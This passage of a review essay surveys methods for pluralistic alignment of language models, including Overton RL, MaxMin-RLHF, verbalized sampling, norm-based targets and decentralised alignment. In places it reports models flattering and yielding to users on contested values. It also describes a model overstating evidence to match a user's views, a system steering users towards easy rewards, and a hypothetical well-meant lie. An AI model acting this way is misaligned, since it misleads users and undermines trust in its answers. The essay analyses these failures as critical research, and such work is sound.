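Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, train a model to set out many viewpoints without a request to do so. Their data consist of everyday situations that raise questions of values, each with a reference list of at least five perspectives. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the training repeats four steps:

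1. The model writes several responses to a prompt, each containing a list of perspectives and a summary.
2. A similarity model pairs the listed perspectives with those in the reference list. Two perspectives form a pair only if each is the other's closest match and they are similar enough, and each can be used once.
3. The response earns a reward for coverage, which is the share of reference perspectives that found a match, and for uniqueness, which is the share of its own perspectives that differ from one another. Coverage counts five times as much, and correct formatting earns a small bonus.
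4. Reinforcement learning makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely.

Suppose the reference list has five perspectives and the model lists four, two of which are equivalent. If the model's list matches three of the five reference perspectives, coverage is 60%. Uniqueness is 75% because three of the model's four perspectives are distinct.

The uniqueness reward keeps the model from padding its list to raise coverage. When Fu and colleagues removed it, the padding made responses increasingly long. But giving uniqueness as much weight as coverage lowered the coverage score from 54.6 to 43.7 on prompts with five reference perspectives.

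The table compares models trained in this way with models explicitly prompted to give several perspectives. The first column shows, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well the answers matched the reference perspectives on held-out prompts. The second shows scores on OP-Bench, a separate test of coverage on social and political questions. Higher is better in both columns.

| Model | Held-out prompts | OP-Bench |
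|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training greatly improved the small model on both tests. It overtook GPT-5.4 on the held-out prompts, although these came from the same dataset as the training data. On OP-Bench, the larger model did slightly better with just a prompt. Fu and colleagues found no loss of general quality. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, rated the trained model's answers higher than the prompted model's on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and factuality.

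The method makes false balance worse in one respect. A language model wrote the original perspectives, and people reviewed them. Where a situation had fewer than five, Fu and colleagues used a language model to add more, so the method rewards a model for finding five perspectives even when there are only two reasonable sides. The coverage reward also treats every perspective alike, however strong the evidence for it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the data may favour the values of majority groups. If they do, a model could score well and still omit the views that critics of default alignment worry most about losing.

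### Steering without stereotypes or flattery

A developer who wants steerable pluralism can put opposing perspectives into training prompts and reward the model for following the one it was given. Sorensen and colleagues suggest using reward models tuned to particular values to score whether an answer is faithful to that perspective. Dierking and colleagues' recognition training restored most of the lost steerability without such prompts.

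Steering a model by group identity can produce caricatures, as it did in Grief-Albert and colleagues' experiments. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can respond strongly to a group label while exaggerating what the group's members think. Sorensen and colleagues recommend testing combinations of attributes, since an older religious woman may not hold the views a model associates with "older", "religious" or "woman" alone. But a survey may include only a handful of people with each combination.

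An assistant told to "answer as a disabled person" has to guess what disabled people think. Specifying a reason instead of an identity avoids much of this problem. For example, "Give priority to people with limited mobility" states what the assistant should weigh.

A steerable model might also tell users what they already believe. Dierking and colleagues think a model should adapt to what it infers about a user as well as to direct instructions, for example by recommending a recipe without animal products after learning that the user is vegan. This is helpful because the user's preference determines which recipes are suitable. But it would be harmful for a model to infer that a user dislikes car-free streets and then overstate the evidence that these streets ruin local shops, because the user's opinion doesn't affect what happened to the shops. A developer could let inferred preferences influence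 recommendations, require an explicit request before the model argues for one side, and keep its factual estimates the same in every case. Existing tests of steerability wouldn't show whether a model does this, because they count any answer that follows the requested perspective as a success.

### Raising the worst-off group's reward

The methods above need a list of perspectives, which a developer may not have. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the raters' choices instead. It proves that a single reward must serve some groups badly when their preferences differ. It then proposes training a separate reward model for each group and maximizing the reward of whichever group is worst off.

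The method infers raters' groups from their choices, so it doesn't need group labels. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. It then retrains each reward model on its assigned raters, reassigns everyone and repeats until the groups stop changing. Finally, it trains the language model in rounds, each time finding the group whose reward is currently lowest and adjusting the model to raise it.

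In the earlier example, 60 of 100 people want blunt criticism of their writing and 40 want gentle criticism. If each person gets a reward of 1 for the preferred kind and 0 for the other, then, leaving aside the KL penalty, the worst-off group does best when the model is blunt half the time and gentle half the time. The split would be the same if only five people wanted gentle criticism, so MaxMin-RLHF doesn't represent groups in proportion to their size. If a tactful but frank reply earns 0.7 from everyone, the model should always write that reply, because an even split gives each group only 0.5. MaxMin-RLHF can therefore make answers less varied, even though it protects groups from neglect.

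The method also has to compare rewards across groups. A group's pairwise choices determine only the differences between its rewards for different answers, so adding a constant to all of its rewards would fit those choices equally well but could change which group counts as worst off. A developer has to choose a common zero point, which is a judgment about fairness that can't be derived from the data.

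In a small test with GPT-2, Chakraborty and colleagues simulated a majority of 80% who wanted positive film reviews and a minority of 20% who wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. A larger test used Tulu2-7B and three pairs of groups, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. The method sorted all the simulated raters into the correct groups within four rounds. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B, averaged over the three pairs. The ratios give the relative sizes of the two groups in the training data.

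| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 55% | 45% |
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 55% | 53% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57% | 57% |

Chakraborty and colleagues emphasize the contrast with unequal groups, where training on a single reward left the minority worse off than no training. But they trained MaxMin-RLHF with equal numbers of raters from each group, so the second row is the fairer comparison. The method gained only two to four points over that row on 50 test prompts. The second group's gain did not appear to make the first group worse off.

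*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that MaxMin-RLHF serves a minority worse as its share of the data falls, so the method's advantage may shrink just when the minority needs it. A likely reason is that a reward model can't learn a group's preferences well from a few raters, so the method maximizes a poor estimate of what they want. Real raters are also harder to sort into groups than simulated ones, because many people hold some views from each group.

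### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Unlike these methods, which all require access to a model's training, verbalized sampling, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, requires only a prompt. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. The standard version tells the model to sample at random from the full distribution of possible responses. A variant asks only for responses with a probability below 10%, and lowering that limit makes the answers more unusual.

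Zhang and colleagues attribute much of mode collapse to raters' bias towards typical text, and they argue that the most typical reply depends on the prompt. For a request for one joke, it is the most familiar joke, but for a request for a set of jokes with probabilities, it is a varied set that should resemble the spread of jokes the model learned in pretraining. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a set of US states with probabilities, its stated probabilities came close to how often the states appeared in a large sample of pretraining text. When asked for one state at a time, models kept repeating a few, such as California and Texas.

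Across poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in meaning as a direct request and raised scores in a human evaluation by 25.7%. It recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety. More capable models benefited more, and Zhang and colleagues found no loss of factual accuracy or safety. Quality declined when they requested too many answers in one prompt, so they collected large sets through several smaller requests.

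The stated probabilities may matter less than the request for several answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that simply asks for all the answers, on simple questions with many valid ones. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o gave 93% of the valid answers under the simple prompt and 78% under the original verbalized sampling prompt, while Llama 8B gave 92% and 89%. The verbalized sampling prompt also puts its instructions in the system message, which comes before the user's request. When the simple prompt went there too, coverage fell to 76% for GPT-4o and 83% for Llama 8B, so the placement seems to account for most of the difference. Listing valid answers is a different task from writing varied fiction, though, and on creative tasks Zhang and colleagues found more variety when the prompt asked for probabilities than when it asked only for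 a list.

If an application shows all five answers, the user gets something close to an Overton response. If it draws one according to the stated probabilities and hides the rest, different users get different answers, and the result is closer to distributional pluralism. The second option uses more computation per answer shown, because the model writes five answers and the user sees only one.

### Whether variety has to be restored in training

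These results weaken the claim that alignment destroys variety, because a model that can write five different jokes on request can still vary its answers. For everyday creative work, asking for several answers is the obvious first remedy.

*PRISM* (2026) argues for changing the training instead, because post-training data and the model's learned weights also affect the loss of variety. Its strongest argument is that in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts, so if all its attempts at a proof follow the same route, it can't learn about any other from the reward. *PRISM* trains a model to produce different kinds of answer in response to a control signal, and reports that this preserves variety during later training on mathematics and programming. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) similarly uses special tokens to select among modes of answering.

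Both methods train the model to vary its answers when it receives a signal, so they partly resemble prompting. They differ from prompting in how reliably the signal works and in whether it can produce answers that no ordinary prompt can. A fair test would have a trained model and a prompted one generate the same amount of text, then ask readers to judge the variety and quality of the results.

A prompt also can't supply information the model lacks or recover a perspective it can no longer identify. Verbalized sampling left about a third of the base model's variety unrecovered, though some of that third was probably bad writing. Asking for five answers doesn't determine which five a user should see, either. Five secular replies to the grieving user would still leave out the one that draws on faith.

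## Targets built on norms, fixed limits or many separate models

A developer needs a standard for what makes an answer good to decide which five answers a grieving user should see. Raters' votes, survey percentages and lists of viewpoints all base that standard on what people prefer or believe. Some researchers think this is a mistake and would base it on the duties of an assistant, the customs of each community, or a few requirements that no majority can overrule. These proposals are mostly arguments, with few experiments so far.

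### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that when companies ask raters to pick the better of two answers, the raters are usually judging whether an answer follows the instructions or avoids harm, rather than reporting what they would like to read. The ratings are therefore evidence about a standard, which is the real target. On this view, RLHF already trains models towards the norms of a role, although developers describe it as matching human preferences.

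When 60 of 100 raters want blunt criticism of their writing and 40 want gentle criticism, default alignment makes the model almost always blunt. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a good assistant doesn't presume to know a person's preferences, or assume that a preference from one context applies in another. If the user pastes in a draft without comment, such an assistant might ask which kind of criticism they want.

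Some choices are hard because people can't rank the options on one scale, as when someone compares two very different careers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an assistant should then help the person understand the choice without pretending to know which option is better. It should also let people's values change but not manipulate them, and it may refuse to help someone harm others.

They don't reject rewards altogether. A single score does little damage when people buy groceries, because they can usually weigh price against quality. It causes more trouble when one system works across many contexts. A developer might make the reward depend on the context, such as the user's instruction. But a system that adds up its rewards over all contexts then gains by steering users towards those where high rewards are easier to get. If rhymed verse typically earns 0.9 and free verse 0.6, the system would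 earn 50% more by persuading people to ask for rhymed verse instead.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest designing such a system to treat different sequences of contexts as incomparable, so that it has no reason to prefer one over another, but they say it is unclear how to do this at scale. The danger is smaller for a chatbot trained with a separate reward for each answer, because it is not rewarded for influencing the next request.

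### Norms that people negotiate

An assistant's duties to its user don't settle what it should do when people's interests conflict. For those cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues turn to contractualism, a family of moral theories in which a rule is justified if the people it affects could agree to it. They propose that the people affected negotiate standards for each kind of system. Assistants would avoid harmful language, for example, and self-driving cars would follow the rules of the road. People would have to accept the standards, but they wouldn't have to agree on how to rank every possible outcome.

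Negotiated rules can protect people whose interests pooled ratings don't reflect. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories, which would raise its pooled rating, but a negotiated rule could give copyright holders a veto. Similarly, if most raters don't notice that an image demeans some group, a developer could give more weight to members of that group, who probably know more about the image's effects.

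One objection is that people won't agree on norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a developer can use rules people would hypothetically accept, and that agreement matters less where a system barely affects outsiders. In those cases, each party can run its own system. This distinction helps sort the complaints about lost variety. People don't need to agree on metaphors, so contractualism permits varied poems, but it gives a developer no particular reason to train for them. Someone also has to guess which rules people would accept. If the developer does this, minority views may disappear again.

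### Fitting the answer to the setting

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) say much alignment research assumes that rational people with enough time and information would end up with one ethics. They doubt this, so they treat disagreement as permanent and ask how people can live together anyway. They argue that societies manage this through courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, without first settling who is right. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, though they write in a personal capacity.

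They would therefore judge a model by whether its behaviour is appropriate to its setting. A mildly offensive joke may be acceptable from a comedy-writing assistant but not from a technical support assistant, even if both use the same model.

Missing context can therefore make answers bland even without biased raters or a high reward weight. A model often sees only the text of a request. Its developers don't know whether the user is in a quiet library or a busy casino, so they choose a default that is safe in the strictest setting. Suppose a joke would please users in nine settings out of ten and offend them in the tenth. If the offence does more than nine times as much harm as the joke does good in each of the other settings, a model that can't distinguish the settings should never tell the joke, although 90% of users would have liked it. An equally capable model with more information could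 tell the joke only in the nine settings where users would like it.

Caution of this kind may well explain noncommittal replies on sensitive subjects. It doesn't explain why models keep comparing time to a river, since comparing it to a thief would offend nobody. There is some evidence that context helps. GPT-4o offered Indian suggestions once the text had an Indian setting, and models used their most common metaphors less often when told that they were startling poets. But neither result shows that caution had been preventing the alternatives.

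Leibo and colleagues recommend giving models more context, letting communities shape the norms of the systems they use, updating those norms in response to continuing feedback, and dividing authority among users, app developers, platforms and regulators. They accept that more context means collecting personal data, and suggest protections such as processing it on the user's device. Another risk is that a model given a user's region and religion can infer the user's opinions from them, and inferences from group labels tend to be exaggerated.

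More controversially, they do not assume that people will come to agree even on questions of fact, because standards of evidence also differ between cultures. But they accept that better information can resolve some disagreements. An assistant could hardly be useful without accepting this, since someone who asks whether a vaccine is safe needs to know what the studies found, whatever their community believes.

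### A floor that no majority can lower

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, want developers to train models for competence, meaning success at what the user is trying to do, within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They call these four requirements a floor and allow pluralism only above it.

Kazeev and Phan base their case on a gap between what people say they want and what they reward. People say they want accurate answers, but in the moment they often prefer agreement, so a model trained on their choices learns to flatter them. Kazeev and Phan add that AI companies publicly reject many widely held values. For example, about 30% of adults worldwide believe that physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. They also cite a survey in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way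 to get certain public services, but this is less direct evidence of people's values, since someone can believe it and still hate it.

They share Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' doubts about preferences but don't trust negotiation either, because people who see nothing wrong with bribery might agree on a rule that permits it.

The limits work as constraints in an optimization problem. The model looks for the most competent answer that is accurate, honest and lawful, and it can always refuse if there is none. It is allowed to help write a persuasive sales pitch, but not to invent a customer testimonial.

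The difference between a constraint and an ordinary goal matters most for well-meant lies. Overstating a treatment's chance of success might persuade a patient to keep taking it. If honesty were one term in an overall score, a large enough health benefit would outweigh it, and the model would learn to lie. If honesty is a constraint, the model can choose what to emphasize but can't exaggerate the odds.

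Kazeev and Phan distinguish three kinds of difference between people:

| Kind of difference | Example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Local convention | Which country's law governs a contract | Infer the answer from context or ask |
| Legitimate trade-off | Economic growth against conservation | Set out the reasonable views or adapt its advice |
| Value that breaches the floor | "Bribery is fine here" | Refuse to treat it as a basis for action |

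This accuracy floor would remove much of the false balance in the Overton target. The claim that a safe vaccine causes autism fails the accuracy test no matter how many people believe it. Unlike pooled votes, the floor also helps to distinguish tasks with one right answer, such as arithmetic, from tasks with many good answers, such as poetry.

It does less for variety among the answers that pass. Kazeev and Phan want developers to reward good outcomes instead of approval, but rewarding outcomes can narrow answers too. A model rewarded for the most promising advice could advise all ten of Kitcher's scientists to take the same approach. Setting out several views helps with a trade-off but doesn't make a model's poems more varied.

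### Whether the floor is culturally neutral

Critics can object that accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness are themselves Western Enlightenment values, which Kazeev and Phan present as if they belonged to no tradition. Kazeev and Phan concede that any defence of the floor belongs to some tradition, but reply that what matters is how one checks each requirement. Accuracy can be checked against reality, competence against results, honesty against the model's own estimates of what is true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone. None of these checks depends on a population's preferences, whereas a society's views on gender roles have no outside benchmark. They add that the alignment community already accepts these standards in practice.

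The reply is most convincing for accuracy, since whether a bridge stands doesn't depend on the engineers' culture. It is weaker for honesty, because societies differ over how much a tactful person may leave unsaid. Kazeev and Phan count strategic incompleteness as dishonest, yet they also list direct and indirect communication as a legitimate difference between cultures. A developer would have to decide which omissions are polite and which are deceptive.

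The bigger difficulty is that the floor may be too low to exclude what they want it to. They credit such commitments with keeping AI from endorsing caste segregation and domestic violence, but by their own count physical punishment in the home is lawful in over 130 jurisdictions. An assistant that told parents it was harmless would be inaccurate, since the World Health Organization has documented the harms. But if a parent accepts the evidence, cares more about obedience, and asks for help in a country where the practice is legal, helping would not obviously breach any of the four requirements. Moral disapproval of same-sex relationships, unlike the claim that they are a disease, doesn't make a factual claim.

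Such values would count as legitimate trade-offs under Kazeev and Phan's criterion. Ruling them out requires a further commitment, such as equal rights or protection from harm, which has no outside benchmark of the kind Kazeev and Phan rely on. The cultural objection therefore fails against much of the floor but succeeds against the extra values needed to reach their conclusions.

### Keeping disagreement visible in conversation

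A model can exactly match the distribution of views in a population and never disagree with anyone. Suppose 60% of users want more car-free streets and 40% don't, and the model agrees with whoever is talking. It will support the policy in 60% of conversations and oppose it in 40%. This satisfies distributional pluralism, but no user hears the other side from the model.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) proposes that models handle disagreement within each conversation through three behaviours: scoping, signalling and repair. Suppose a user says the city should close its centre to cars, and the assistant is inclined to agree. Scoping means making clear that this is one view among several. Signalling means mentioning the conflict with other values, such as access for people with limited mobility. Repair means that if the user then argues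 back, the assistant changes its position only for a reason, such as learning that the only bus route runs through the centre, and not because the user keeps repeating "you're wrong".

Vishwarupe and colleagues turned these ideas into a score and tested it on 198 cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 with GPT-4o. Both models tended to move towards the user's view, and the quality of their repair was low. The researchers call this a small-scale illustration. They acknowledge that someone has to decide which reasons count as principled, and people who disagree about car-free streets may disagree about that too.

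They see no straightforward way to train for repair with current methods, because raters reward whichever reply removes the user's displeasure. That seems too pessimistic, since raters could read the whole exchange and mark down a model that reverses its position when the user has offered no new argument. A harder problem is that users like agreement. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on single-voice chatbots, cites a study by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic chatbots endorsed users' beliefs and opinions almost 50% more than people judging the same situations did. Users also trusted and preferred those chatbots. A company's ratings might therefore fall if it trained its model to keep its position when users object.

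Repair also wouldn't make a model's objections varied. A repaired model could still give every supporter of car-free streets the same counterargument.

### Letting communities align their own models

Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, object less to the content of the norms than to who sets them. They draw on the philosopher Michel Foucault's account of how power and knowledge reinforce each other. Alignment lets a few companies decide which views from its training text a model repeats and which it suppresses. As people come to rely on the model, those choices begin to look normal. Peter and Devlin want to transfer some of this control to the communities that use a system and to design alignment for particular uses.

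They illustrate the argument with two uses that call for different kinds of variety, a chatbot that advises voters and a character in a video game. A bigoted or fanatical character may improve a game, but a voting adviser fails if it argues for only one party.

Peter and Devlin doubt that hiring a wider range of raters would be enough. Raters with heavy workloads and strict quality checks tend to give the answers they think the company wants, so their own views may never enter the data. Consulting the public can also have little effect. Anthropic helped collect principles from about 1,000 Americans but, according to Peter and Devlin, adopted only one of the publicly chosen principles in its later models.

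LaCroix likewise treats alignment as a question of governance. A system can perform well and be open to inspection yet still serve some people at the expense of others, and the people it serves badly often have the least power to correct it.

Decentralization can also mean dividing the world into large cultural blocs. In the opinion piece *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, Gardels expects each region to align AI with its own sensitivities. He quotes a Chinese regulator's demand that AI content embody "core socialist values", and the French entrepreneur Arthur Mensch's warning that American models are shaping other cultures. Competing blocs could produce different models, but a state that controls its region's model can suppress dissent within that region. This is far from what Peter and Devlin have in mind, because users would have no more control than before.

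### Would separate models bring more variety?

Separate models add variety only where communities prefer different answers, and each model can still suppress the answers preferred by a minority of its own community. Suppose two communities of equal size choose between answers A and B, the base model gives each answer half the time, and reward optimization uses β = 10. The table compares one model trained on everyone's ratings with a separate model for each community.

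| Share who prefer A in each community | How often the pooled model gives A | How often the separate models give A |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 50% | 98.3% and 1.7% |
| 60% and 55% | 95% | 98.3% and 88% |

In the first row, half of all answers are A whether the model is pooled or separate. The pooled model gives everyone a mixture, while each separate model almost always gives its own community's majority answer. In the second row, both majorities prefer A, so the separate models give it 93% of the time on average, hardly different from 95%. A community could avoid this by choosing a target other than the default, for instance by fixing the share of each view in advance. The benefit would then come at least partly from the new target, which a single shared model could also use.

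Shared origins limit the gain further. Under Leibo and colleagues' approach, communities can adapt copies of one base model while its provider keeps basic safety limits in place. Fortier and colleagues' experiments suggest that such copies would keep many of the base model's most common metaphors, such as time as a river. A community that supplied examples about religion and family life might well change the model's answers on those subjects without changing its metaphors. The similarity between different developers' models also suggests that separate post-training doesn't guarantee different answers.

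A researcher could test this by aligning copies of one base model with ratings from different communities, then aligning more copies with random subsets of the combined ratings. If the community models differed from one another no more than the random-subset models did, separate alignment would have added nothing.

Separate models might also divide users into like-minded groups. In the first row of the table, someone who prefers A but lives in the community that prefers B would almost never get A, and their neighbours would almost never see it either. Ghosh and colleagues worry that agreeable chatbots create echo chambers, and a model trained on the local majority's ratings could strengthen them. But people can use more than one model, and Zollman's simulations suggest that partly separate groups can preserve a promising option, though only if they eventually share results. The case for decentralized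 alignment doesn't yet include an experiment on whether communities would read one another's answers.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest showing several personas with different perspectives side by side in one interface, so that users compare answers instead of receiving a finished one. This needs only one model and doesn't separate users from one another. But the personas inherit that model's gaps, and a persona based on a social group can become a caricature. Ghosh and colleagues also point out that researchers have mostly evaluated pluralistic systems with automated scores or expert ratings, so we know little about how ordinary users respond to them.

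### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written down

Two leading developers now publish standards for how their models should behave. Anthropic sets out its standards for its Claude models in *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026). OpenAI has a Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

Anthropic has chosen something close to Overton pluralism for politics. In *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, learntechmaury observes that the constitution mostly avoids taking sides on specific values, apart from a short list of absolute prohibitions. Claude should "engage respectfully with a wide range of perspectives" and lean towards balanced information on political questions. In a separate statement on political even-handedness, Anthropic adds that Claude should not volunteer political opinions and should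 stay factually accurate on every topic. Anthropic's stated reason is users' independence, since a model that argues more persuasively for one side, or won't engage with some arguments, fails to help people form their own judgments.

A balanced answer is still supposed to be clear. According to hugobowne's notes on *Claude's Constitution*, honesty there includes being calibrated and free of "epistemic cowardice", which usually means giving evasive answers to avoid controversy.

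OpenAI puts more emphasis on freedom. When it announced an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI said AI should let people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions, even on controversial subjects. It linked this to a section called "Seek the truth together". Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reported that this version also ranked OpenAI's rules above instructions from developers who build on its models, and developers' instructions above users'. Users can therefore steer the model, but only within limits set by OpenAI and developers.

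These are deliberate targets for contested questions. They combine a role norm, that an assistant should help people think for themselves, with an accuracy requirement much like Kazeev and Phan's. Neither company's approach to politics should be described as default alignment. Creative work is different because freedom to create determines what a user may ask for, but not how much stories vary between users. A model could respect that freedom completely and still give a thousand users the same plot, or name the doctor Amelia in every story.

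The companies also keep most of the authority over these standards. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with the Spec, and changed parts of it where they didn't. The public had some influence, but OpenAI decided which changes to make. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* notes that Anthropic's document doesn't settle who must approve amendments to it. Contractualists want the people affected to negotiate the standards, and neither arrangement does this.

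Some of the evidence that the models follow these standards comes from the companies themselves. Maginative reported that OpenAI had begun to test how closely its models keep to the Spec, and Anthropic has an evaluation called Constitutional Adherence. Such tests can show whether a model gives political opinions unprompted or refuses to discuss one side's arguments. But researchers would have to ask the same contested question many times to see whether the balanced answers keep leaving out the same view.

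Independent results are less encouraging, though they cover only part of the question. Vishwarupe and colleagues found that both companies' models yielded to users on contested values, but they tested models older than the January 2026 constitution. The best recent evidence on creative work is Schaeffer and colleagues' metaphor test, which included models from both companies. A river still appeared in four out of five answers.
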